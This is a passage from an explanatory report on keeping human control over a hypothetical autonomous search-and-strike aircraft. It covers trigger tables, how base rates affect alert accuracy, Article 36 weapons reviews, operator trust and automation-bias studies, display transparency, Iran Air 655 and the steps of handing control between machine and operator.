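| Condition | Machine action | Person told | Time to respond | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags a vehicle as a launcher while the link works | Holds fire, keeps the vehicle in view, and sends its image, position, score and any earlier refusal | Operator | 60 seconds, after which silence counts as refusal | No attack until the operator has verified the vehicle, checked for civilians and approved |
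| Visibility drops below 3 km, the lowest value in the tests | Stops recommending targets, withdraws open recommendations and keeps recording | Operator, and the commander after five minutes | 2 minutes to move the search, after which the aircraft leaves the area | No attack, because the weapons review covers only the tested visibility |
| No valid signal from the operator for 10 seconds | Makes its weapons safe, cancels approvals it has not carried out and follows its lost-link route | Operator and commander, through an alarm at the ground station | None, because the aircraft acts at once | No new attack, because the weapons review assumed an operator's approval |

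When operators, lawyers and engineers write the rows together, they find disagreements that would otherwise surface in flight. Suppose the lawyer proposes the condition "civilians near the vehicle" and the action "hold fire". The engineer objects that the camera cannot pick out people on foot from search height, so the condition would never trigger. The team can then make the aircraft descend for a closer look, have the operator check for civilians, or forbid attacks within a set distance of houses and roads. Any of these might work, but an instruction the machine cannot carry out would be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

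The column for response times also contains a legal choice. If silence counted as consent, the operator could only veto attacks, which would put the human on the loop instead of in it, and a dropped headset could lead to a strike. The column for the person told is there because a machine that changes what it is doing must alert someone who can act on the change. Failure to do so is an old danger in aviation. Ford cites a US Defense Science Board study on accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around, a climb to make another landing attempt.

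The row on lost contact describes a cautious setting. A force that wanted the aircraft to keep attacking after losing contact would need a different row, with different evidence and legal approval.

### From a test score to a legal judgement

The score that comes with each alert needs the most explanation. Suppose the square contains 10 launchers and 990 other vehicles, and the detector flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 49.5 other vehicles, so only about 16% of its 59 alerts are correct.

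The general rule is

share of alerts that are right = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where *r* is the proportion of launchers among all vehicles, *c* the share of launchers that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, this gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16.

The detector has not malfunctioned, and an engineer could truthfully report that it classifies 95% of vehicles correctly. But a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%, because it would be right about the 990 ordinary vehicles.

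Test data can make this mistake easier to make. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that developers may have to over-represent rare classes in their data so that the software learns to recognise them, although the data as a whole should take real-world distributions into account. With the same software and error rates, 95% of the alerts would be right in a test where half the vehicles were launchers. A lawyer who saw only that result would greatly overestimate the share of alerts that would be right in the square.

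For the engineer, the calculation means that reducing false flags matters more than catching every launcher, since most alerts come from the 990 other vehicles. To make half the alerts right, the engineer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to just under 1%. To make nine in ten right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to show the detector about 3,000 varied ordinary vehicles without a single false flag.

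The operator should expect about five of every six alerts to be wrong, and needs enough time to find out which ones. If the alerts arrive at an even pace, about 40 of the 59 would come in the 27 minutes before the jamming. Checking those 40 at 60 seconds each would take 40 minutes, so the first row of the trigger table cannot work in this traffic. The team has to slow the search, add an operator or accept fewer alerts.

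The lawyer learns that an alert cannot count as verification of a target, which has to come from something else, such as the operator's own look at the vehicle or a different kind of sensor. A second pass by the same camera adds little if the software makes the same mistake about the same lorry each time. The lawyer also needs to know what the 990 other vehicles are. An enemy tank flagged by mistake may still be a lawful target, but a crane lorry on a building site is almost certainly not.

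The approval also depends heavily on a working link. If the aircraft were free to fire at everything it flagged after minute 27, it would flag about 19 vehicles in the rest of the square, about 16 of which would not be launchers. By contrast, in a military depot where 100 of 1,000 vehicles were launchers, about 68% of alerts would be right. A legal approval should therefore state the mix of vehicles it assumes. That mix is often the least certain figure in the calculation, because the enemy is hiding the launchers and nobody knows how many there are.

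### The weapons review

The weapons review is the lawyer's formal opportunity to raise all this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, but it does not prescribe a procedure. The United States is not bound by the article but runs its own reviews. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), each American service has a department responsible for these reviews, and a reviewer who rejects a weapon may list the corrections that would allow it to pass next time.

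A review covers the weapon itself and how a force expects to use it. The law forbids any weapon that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that is inherently indiscriminate because nobody can aim it or control its effects. Ford argues that autonomy does not by itself put a weapon in either category, so the harder part of the review concerns normal and expected use. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) also includes normal and expected use as part of a thorough Australian review. The sentence on intended use is legally important because the approval covers only that use.

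Ford recommends reviewing an autonomous weapon when it moves from research to development, again before fielding, and periodically after that. In practice, however, reviews typically come too late in acquisition for lawyers, engineers and users to improve a design together, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study. The study describes a way to start that discussion during design, and the UK Ministry of Defence likewise requires legal advice at the start of an AI project. A lawyer who joins early can ask for a setting that makes the weapons safe when the link fails. Requesting the same change after production begins causes delays and adds costs.

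To judge the invented aircraft, the lawyer would need from the engineers:

- the catch rate and the rate of false flags for each kind of vehicle, with the number tested;
- results at the edges of the operating envelope, and the aircraft's behaviour beyond them;
- the differences between the test range and the place of use;
- pictures of typical mistakes;
- an account of who does what in each mode, including after the link fails;
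- the exact version of the software that produced the results.

The UK Ministry of Defence already requires much of this. Its teams must test across the envelope, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. They must also analyse how functions are divided between people and the AI in every mode, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews. Small trials give only a rough estimate of performance. If the detector caught 38 of 40 launchers, it would score 95%, but its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

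Test results also apply only to the conditions that produced them. Ford imagines a test of the Harpy, an Israeli uncrewed aircraft that loiters until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. If the Harpy told military from civilian objects 98% of the time in dry, sunny weather, that result would be irrelevant to its use at night or in rain or fog. Training data can cause a similar problem. Software that learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in woodland may rely partly on the trees and fail to recognise a tank in the desert. Few lawyers would think to ask about this, so Ford wants either a mixed team or lawyers with enough technical training to understand the tests.

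A single review suited ammunition fairly well, because a bullet behaves the same by day as by night, and next year's batch should match this year's. Software, however, can change after its review. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector to stop flagging crane lorries. Its false flags fall from 5% to 2%, but its catch rate also falls from 95% to 85%, so the figures in the original review no longer describe the aircraft. In the square with 1,000 vehicles, there would be 28 alerts instead of 59, and 30% of them would be right. The lawyer would probably welcome the update. The pilots of the crewed jets might not, since the detector would miss 1.5 launchers on average instead of 0.5.

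The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of old behaviour as well as new after an update, because retraining can erase abilities the software had before. Systems that learn during operations would be even harder to review. Ford wants reviewers to ask whether all systems of the same type receive the same training and whether they keep learning in the field. If each of twelve aircraft learned from its own operator's refusals, they would soon behave slightly differently from one another.

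One option is to approve a minimum level of performance within a stated range of conditions, rather than a single version of the software, and to require new tests after each change, followed by a new review if necessary. Engineers could then fix faults quickly. But the lawyer would be approving software that does not exist yet, and much would depend on whether the tests could detect a drop in performance.

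It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, because such software may not count as a "means or method of warfare". Müller and colleagues suggest that the rule arguably covers even AI used in decisions on whether to resort to force. But they doubt that a reviewer could reach a conclusive answer, because nobody can fully determine in advance how such a system will behave. Britain's assurance rules apply to decision-support software whether or not it counts as a weapon.

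### Secrets of state and of business

A common description works only if everyone who needs it is allowed to read it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, and possibly higher, because the collection may reveal more than its parts. The people who know why the detector fails under camouflage nets may therefore be unable to tell the operator. A practical remedy is to separate the failure from its explanation, since the operator needs to know that the detector misses launchers under nets, but not which intelligence photographs the engineers used to discover this.

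Suppliers also keep some information secret. CETaS found that outsourcing parts of a system's development may reduce the government's direct oversight of design, although national security bodies need industry's help to keep up with the technology. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on a civilian project, calls the conflict between intellectual property and safety fundamental. It discusses a partial remedy based on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A supplier could write its part of the case as a closed module, so that the customer sees the claims but not the inner workings.

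A closed module may be enough for the lawyer if the customer can test the claims independently. The armed forces can test a detector on 3,000 lorries of their own choosing without seeing its code. But they need the code, or at least the training data, to find out why it fails and whether the next version will fail in the same way. The customer and supplier should therefore agree on access before they sign a contract. The UK Ministry of Defence advises its teams to consider access to data and algorithms as well as finished models, and to make clear who owns each of these and who owns the tests.

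Even with full access, somebody has to be able to interpret the evidence. When the ministry issued JSP 936 in November 2024, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. It described the document as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Some of these gaps have since begun to close. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee responsible AI, and the law firm Burges Salmon describes a new handbook that guides practitioners through the life of a system. Outside help remains scarce. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found limits on both supply and demand for assurance services.

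### Ten days for a legal review

Reviewers may also have very little time. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems, which detect uncrewed aircraft or bring them down. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, and non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not need extensive review. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, is slightly less strict, with "generally within 10 days". The memo would not apply to the invented aircraft, because it hunts vehicles, but a similar deadline could easily apply to it.

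The memo also requires everyone who approves such systems to treat delay as an operational risk and to use relevant approvals and test results from elsewhere in the government. They must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an approver does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

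There is a serious case for this speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some of them reportedly in coordinated swarms. Delay endangers the troops there. Much of the work is also repetitive, and several services may be reviewing the same jammer. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments, approved safety measures and threat intelligence for weapon safety reviews. This store would come close to a common description for a whole class of weapons. A device that brings down a small drone with nobody aboard also generally raises fewer questions about distinction than an aircraft that searches for crewed vehicles among civilian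 traffic.

The 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the required information, so in principle the deadline shortens the legal review but not the testing. Much then depends on who decides that the file is complete. A lawyer who discovers on day three that nobody tested the weapon near a town cannot arrange a test by day ten. The lawyer must either refuse, with a signed explanation to a task force whose job includes removing delays, or approve without the evidence. Neither ExecutiveGov nor the department's announcement mentions a similar duty to explain an approval.

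Reusing old approvals has a similar weakness. A jammer that was safe on a desert range may disrupt civilian signals beside an airport, and a drone that falls harmlessly on sand may kill someone in a street. The memo partly guards against this by letting the services skip a repeat weapons safety review only if the system, configuration and use are the same and no material change creates a new risk. The department also says the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

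It is hard to know how much reviews have delayed autonomous weapons so far. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, so that review, at least, had not caused any delay. Ten days seems reasonable for a lawyer who has followed a weapon since its design and receives a complete description with the evidence attached, but it is too short for one who first hears of the weapon when the file arrives. If American reviews come as late in acquisition as the Australian ones, many lawyers will be in that position.

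Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo on 5 November. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and that the new version omits a line about coordinating a "fielding review". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. Some outside evidence may come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which announced in April that it would examine how far the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems.

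## How an operator comes to understand and trust the machine

An agreed description of a system is little help if the operator cannot use it in the minute available for a decision. In that minute the operator relies on a mental model, a working understanding of what the system detects, what it misses and what it will do next.

### Where the picture comes from

Training gives the operator a first version of this picture, and the display adjusts it from minute to minute. Experience corrects it over many flights, but only if someone tells the operator how each case turned out. On the invented flight, the operator who refuses a vehicle at minute 13 may never learn whether it was a launcher.

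Practice also changes how people take in new information. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, explains that practice builds schemas, general patterns into which people fit what they see. Expert chess players, for example, differ from novices in the patterns and search strategies they can remember. After fifty flights, an operator will recognise many alerts at a glance, but may also force an unfamiliar case into a familiar pattern.

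Team members share a mental model when they have the same understanding of what matters to their work. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of later experiments, lists what human teams come to share: knowledge of their surroundings, their equipment, each other's skills and habits, and how they work together. The search aircraft's operator and commander should agree on who may approve force, what silence after an alert means and what the aircraft will do if the link fails, but they don't need to know how the detector's neural network is built. The aircraft has no mental model in the human sense, but its settings have to match what the operator and commander believe about it.

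Armies already have a way to check whether people share an understanding. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two American briefings. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and in a back brief they explain in detail how they will carry it out and handle the risks. In 2003, an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit at Nasiriyah in Iraq. Madison and colleagues blame the misunderstandings there partly on units that relied on radio without face-to-face briefings.

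The same method could test how well an operator understands a machine. Before take-off, the operator would tell the commander what the aircraft will do if it flags a launcher beside a road, or if jamming starts while an approval is pending. An engineer would then run both cases in a simulator. If the simulated aircraft does something else, either the operator's understanding or the aircraft's settings need correcting.

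### Knowing where the errors are

A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single alert is correct. In the invented square, with its 10 launchers and 990 other vehicles, the detector produces about 59 alerts, of which 49 or 50 are false. Most of those false alerts could come from one type of vehicle. For example, if 40 of the 990 are crane lorries, the detector might flag 32 of them but only 17 or 18 of the other 950.

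An operator who knows only that one alert in six is right has to spend 60 seconds on each. About 40 alerts arrive in the 27 minutes before the jamming, so checking them all would take about 40 minutes. If the operator also knows about the cranes, they can look for one first and may be able to dismiss a crane lorry in ten seconds. About 22 of the 40 alerts are crane lorries, which would take less than four minutes in total. The other 18 would take 18 minutes, so the operator could check all 40 in about 22 minutes.

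A detector with a lower average error rate could be harder to work with. Suppose a rival product wrongly flags 4% of ordinary vehicles instead of 5%, but nobody has found a pattern in its errors. It would produce about 33 alerts before the jamming, and the operator would need 33 minutes to check them. The less accurate detector is more useful here because the operator knows where it goes wrong.

This works only if a person can see what the software misses. An enemy who learns of the habit can also exploit it by disguising launchers as crane lorries, which the operator would dismiss in ten seconds. Chen and colleagues similarly say that an operator should know in which terrain an uncrewed vehicle tends to be unreliable.

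### Trust that matches performance

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the current conditions. An operator who over-trusts a machine follows it when it is wrong, or misses a problem because no alarm sounded, while one who under-trusts it rejects good advice. The table adapts a scheme from Chen and colleagues to the aircraft's alerts.

| Alert | Operator's decision | What it suggests about trust |
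|---|---|---|
| Correct: the vehicle is a launcher | Accepts the identification | Calibrated |
| Correct | Rejects it | Under-trust |
| Wrong: the vehicle is a lorry | Rejects it | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Over-trust |

A single decision proves little about whether an operator's trust in the machine is sound. An operator who rejected every alert without looking would be right five times out of six but would never find a launcher, so testers have to measure how often people accept correct alerts as well as how often they reject wrong ones. An operator can also rightly reject the machine's answer but replace it with another wrong one.

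Chen and colleagues link under-trust mainly to frequent false alarms, so it is the more obvious danger with this detector. Over-trust is more likely with highly reliable systems, especially if the operator is inexperienced or overloaded. An update that removes most of the false alarms could therefore replace under-trust with over-trust, as operators who used to check everything begin to check very little.

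It also matters what people trust the machine to do. Wood draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who separate trust that a machine is capable and reliable (performance trust) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). A targeting system could find enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them. A commander who calls it trustworthy because it finds the vehicles may be badly wrong to rely on it to protect the civilians.

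### What the display should show

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sets out what a display should tell an operator about a machine. It borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. The model applies these steps to the machine's own behaviour:

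- Level 1 covers what the machine is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions. At minute 12, the screen shows that the aircraft is circling a vehicle and recommends it as a target.
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints the machine has taken into account. The screen might show that the detector matched the outline of a raised launch tube, and that the nearest protected building is 600 metres away.
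- Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are. The screen might show that the vehicle will reach a village in four minutes, give or take one.

In Endsley's theory, the levels of situation awareness build on one another, but a display may leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also insist that more transparency need not mean more trust. If the added information shows that the machine is unreliable, the display should lead people to trust it less.

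### Tests of the displays

Most of the experiments on this model date from before 2018 and used far simpler software than today's. The 2018 review describes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which college students managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. A planning program recommended vehicles and routes, sometimes wrongly. The students saw the plan alone, with reasons, or with reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. They were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they saw all of this information. Their response times and reported workload did not increase with the added information.

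Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and tested uncertainty separately from the other forecasts. The students again performed best when the screen showed everything, and their workload did not increase, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. Another early study, by Helldin and colleagues in 2014, is closer to the invented mission because its participants used software to help them classify targets. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved their classifications and their trust, but it also slowed them down and increased their workload, which may be too much for an operator with 60 seconds per alert.

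More detail can also do harm. In two further experiments from the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, seeing the reason made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. Those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust than those who saw only the reason. The review suggests that the time was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago, for example, may have cleared.

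In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the results depended more on personality. Reasons seemed to hurt people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

A targeting display has to convey how old an image is, because the operator needs this to verify the target. Designers can make the age easier to use by showing how far the target could have moved. If an image of a lorry driving at 40 km/h is three minutes old, the lorry could now be 2 km away, and a circle on the map would show this at once.

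In a more recent test from civil aviation, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers watch two programs direct simulated traffic. One program, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, optimises the routes of many aircraft together. For each decision, the screen highlighted the other aircraft that the program treated as relevant. For Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

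The highlighting let controllers diagnose mistakes. They saw, for example, that Hawk was treating it as a problem when one aircraft was catching up with another at 12 knots, a speed a controller called "basically nothing". Falcon's complete plans gave them more information but were harder to take in. Their trust ultimately depended on whether the programs worked to a controller's professional standard, and it fell further each time they saw the same failure. The findings are preliminary and consist of the controllers' comments, with no measurements of accuracy or workload.

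None of these displays used a language model to write its explanations, so the older results may not apply to displays that do. A language model can give a fluent reason for any recommendation, including a wrong one. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) warns that explanations in general make people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. People tend to believe a teammate who shows no sign of deceit, and a machine never shows any. Explaining how the machine reached its answer also does little to help people who don't know how to find the right answer themselves.

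Ryseff's warning and Mercado's result can be reconciled if explanations help mainly when operators can check them. Forecasts and uncertainty gave the students something to compare with what they already knew about the mission. Similarly, a statement that the detector found a launch tube is useful if the operator can see in the picture that the object is actually a crane, but much less useful if the picture is a blur.

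### Who follows bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested it in a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

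In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They also scored each participant's background in AI by combining measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience.

When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

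The curve alone cannot show who trusted the AI appropriately, because changing an answer was sometimes the right thing to do. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers least, even less than the beginners whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to algorithms. The participants who did poorly in practice provide better evidence of appropriate trust, because the share of their changes that corrected a mistake rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement, whereas a trained operator would have more.

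Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

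The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while testing made little difference to the public. Calibrated trust should respond to testing in this way, but the study cannot show that military training caused it, because the cadets were better at the task to begin with, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public.

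Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). They take this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the habit of discarding good advice because it comes from a machine. But these figures probably include many rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the study's count of 516. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so most of the apparent rejections may have been agreement. This finding is therefore much less solid than the result on wrong advice.

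Other research has asked future officers what they think of AI rather than watching them use it. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) questions the common assumption that cadets will trust AI in future wars. According to the podcast Conversations on Strategy, it develops an idea from an earlier article by Sparrow and Adam Henschke, "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs". In a centaur team a human directs machines, while in a minotaur team a machine directs humans. Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research as finding that soldiers trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its use and oversight, which would fit a preference for centaurs.

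West Point's figures suggest that its cadets are also cautious about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 6.9 percentage points, while in the comparison group those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that serving personnel also question the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy, and that their trust depends partly on regulatory oversight. These attitudes do not show how the same people would act if they had ten seconds to respond to an alert.

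### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it fired its missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Members of the crew had reported a descending aircraft with a military code, which is what they would have expected from an attacking F-14 fighter. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

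Aegis had data indicating that the aircraft was an airliner, but people had to draw that conclusion, and the crew believed the data showed the opposite. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, which makes the machine's role sound clearer than it was. More trust in Aegis would not have helped the crew, because they thought they were already relying on it.

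A different display might have helped. The crew's display showed altitude as a number, so they had to compare readings over time to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In terms of Chen and colleagues' model, the crew had the basic facts but had to work out what would come next. Under stress, they seem to have relied on their expectations instead.

Crews have also relied on machines that were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which tracking and identification errors by American Patriot missile systems contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Telling crews in general to trust the machine more would have been dangerous in the Patriot's case, and telling them to trust it less would not have corrected the misreadings on the Vincennes.

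### Training with one system, as dog handlers do

Wood proposes that operators learn to understand an opaque system mainly by becoming familiar with it. The comparison with working dogs suggests that they should start working with the system while engineers are still training it. They should see its training data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. After each mission, they should help the technicians find out what went wrong.

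Working with a machine for months can teach an operator things that a list of known errors cannot. Wood points out that a hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch an object on command, but the retriever ignores obstacles while the guide dog puts its owner's safety first. Two detectors with the same test score could differ just as much in how they behave, and somebody who has worked with one of them for months is likely to notice. Ryseff similarly argues for repeated practice under realistic conditions and for including prototypes in military exercises early. The controllers in Procter and colleagues' study also adjusted their trust as they watched the programs at work. The proposal to train operators as handlers is plausible but untested, because none of this work compares operators who trained that way with operators who did not.

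Wood also argues that trust does not require transparency, since people trust one another and their dogs without seeing how they think. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. But Wood concedes that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animal will do, and with weapons, prediction matters more than trust. A weapon's handler could likewise gain confidence in it faster than they learn how it will behave.

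Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in other ways. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, usually in one situation, while a software error may come from bad training data or enemy interference and indicate a fault in the whole system. If many aircraft share the software, they may all make the same mistake. Sharing software also has an advantage, because when one handler discovers a weakness, every handler can be briefed on it the next day.

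Operators can also become too attached to a machine. One American bomb-disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, although armies buy such robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software, which would be loaded into an expendable vehicle before each mission, so that they keep the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

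Software can also change suddenly. A dog learns slowly and in its handler's presence, but engineers can replace a detector between two flights, leaving the handler with a mental model of the old one. Wood's solution is to involve handlers in repairs and give them a say in any retraining. This would at least warn them of a change, but it would not make them familiar with the new version. They would have to fly with it, or at least test it in a simulator, before relying on their instincts again.

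Handlers also learn much more from experience about false alerts than about missed launchers. Over 20 flights like the invented one, a handler would see nearly 1,000 false alerts and become very familiar with the crane lorries. The detector would also miss about ten launchers, but the handler would not see these errors because a missed launcher produces no alert. Handlers can learn about them only on a training range, where instructors know the position of every launcher and can show them afterwards which ones the detector missed.

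## How control passes from machine to person and back

An operator who understands a machine well still needs time to take over from it. When the hypothetical aircraft flags a vehicle at minute 12, the operator may be writing a report or studying another corner of the square. They have 60 seconds to notice the alert, work out what the aircraft has found and decide whether it may fire.

### The steps of a handover

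A handover from machine to person has seven steps. Some can overlap. For example, a driver can put both hands on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. A failure at any step can leave the machine acting alone, or neither the machine nor the person acting.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A condition set in advance comes true | It never comes true although the situation needs a person, or it comes true so often that people stop reacting |
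| Alert | The machine signals for a person | The signal appears on a screen nobody is watching, or looks like a routine message |
| Noticing | The operator turns to the alert | The operator is busy, tired or away from the desk |
| Regaining situation awareness | The operator works out what is happening and what comes next | The display leaves out what led up to the alert, and the operator fills the gap with expectations |
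| Decision | The operator chooses what to do | Time runs out, or automation bias takes the place of checking |
| Command | The operator enters the decision and the system carries it out | The system is in a mode in which the command does something else |
| Confirmation | Both sides register who now has control | The message gets lost, and each side treats the other as being in control |

Confirming a handover is easy to neglect because it comes after the hard decision. Suppose the link is fading at minute 26 and the operator orders the aircraft to hand over steering. The aircraft receives the order, leaves its search pattern and waits for steering commands, but its confirmation is lost on the way back. The operator assumes the order failed and the aircraft is still searching, so nobody is steering it.

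Sending more confirmations cannot settle who has control, because over a link that can lose messages, whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Engineers can work around this with time limits. The aircraft takes back its steering if it receives no valid signal for 10 seconds, and the ground station stops transmitting if it receives nothing from the aircraft for 10 seconds. About 20 seconds after the last message reaches the ground, the operator can be sure that the aircraft has control, without any further message. Until then, the operator cannot be sure whether the aircraft is steering itself, which may be dangerous if it is flying towards a hill.

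### Planned, requested, forced or seized

In a planned handover, such as the shift change at minute 20, both people know the time in advance and can go through the situation before control passes. But because the handover feels routine and nothing seems urgent, a tired operator may forget to mention the refused crane lorry.

When the machine requests a handover, as at minute 12, the software sets the timing, which may be bad for the person. When a failure forces a handover, the person may get no alert, because the fault that stops the machine can also stop it from signalling. The jamming at minute 27 forces a handover in the other direction, from the operator to the aircraft.

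A person can also take control without a prompt from the machine. This is the most demanding case because no alert draws their attention to the problem. They must follow events closely enough to see that the machine is going wrong, and they need a stop command that works in every mode.

The operator also needs to know what the software will do when it gets control back. If the operator steers around a rain shower and then lets the aircraft resume its search, the software may return to the point where it left its pattern or carry on from its present position. If it carries on from its present position, it will skip part of the square.

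### Setting the trigger

Designers have to decide how sure a machine must be before it carries on without a person. Let *p* be the probability that a situation needs human attention, *M* the cost of missing such a situation, and *F* the cost of a needless request. A request is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If failing to make a needed request does 20 times as much harm as making a needless one, the machine should ask whenever *p*, the probability that a request is needed, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Of the requests that barely pass this threshold, 20 out of 21 will be unnecessary, but the threshold is still right. The operator may understandably disagree and start to ignore the requests, which makes them useless.

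The invented detector has the same trade-off, since its present setting produces more alerts than the operator can check. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80% of launchers instead of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles instead of 5%. It would produce about 18 alerts in the whole square, 8 of them correct, and only 12 would come before the jamming. The operator could check each one. But the detector would miss two launchers on average instead of 0.5, and no handover would start for the launchers it missed.

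A trigger can also depend on the operating envelope. Under the team's trigger table, the aircraft stops recommending targets when visibility drops below 3 km. If haze makes visibility drift between 2.9 and 3.1 km, the aircraft will stop and start every few seconds, and the operator will lose track of whether anything is looking for launchers. Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, as in a thermostat. The aircraft might stop at 3 km and resume only after visibility has stayed above 3.5 km for two minutes. This reduces search time. On a day when visibility is mostly 3.2 km, which is inside the tested range, a single dip below 3 km would end the recommendations for the rest of the flight.

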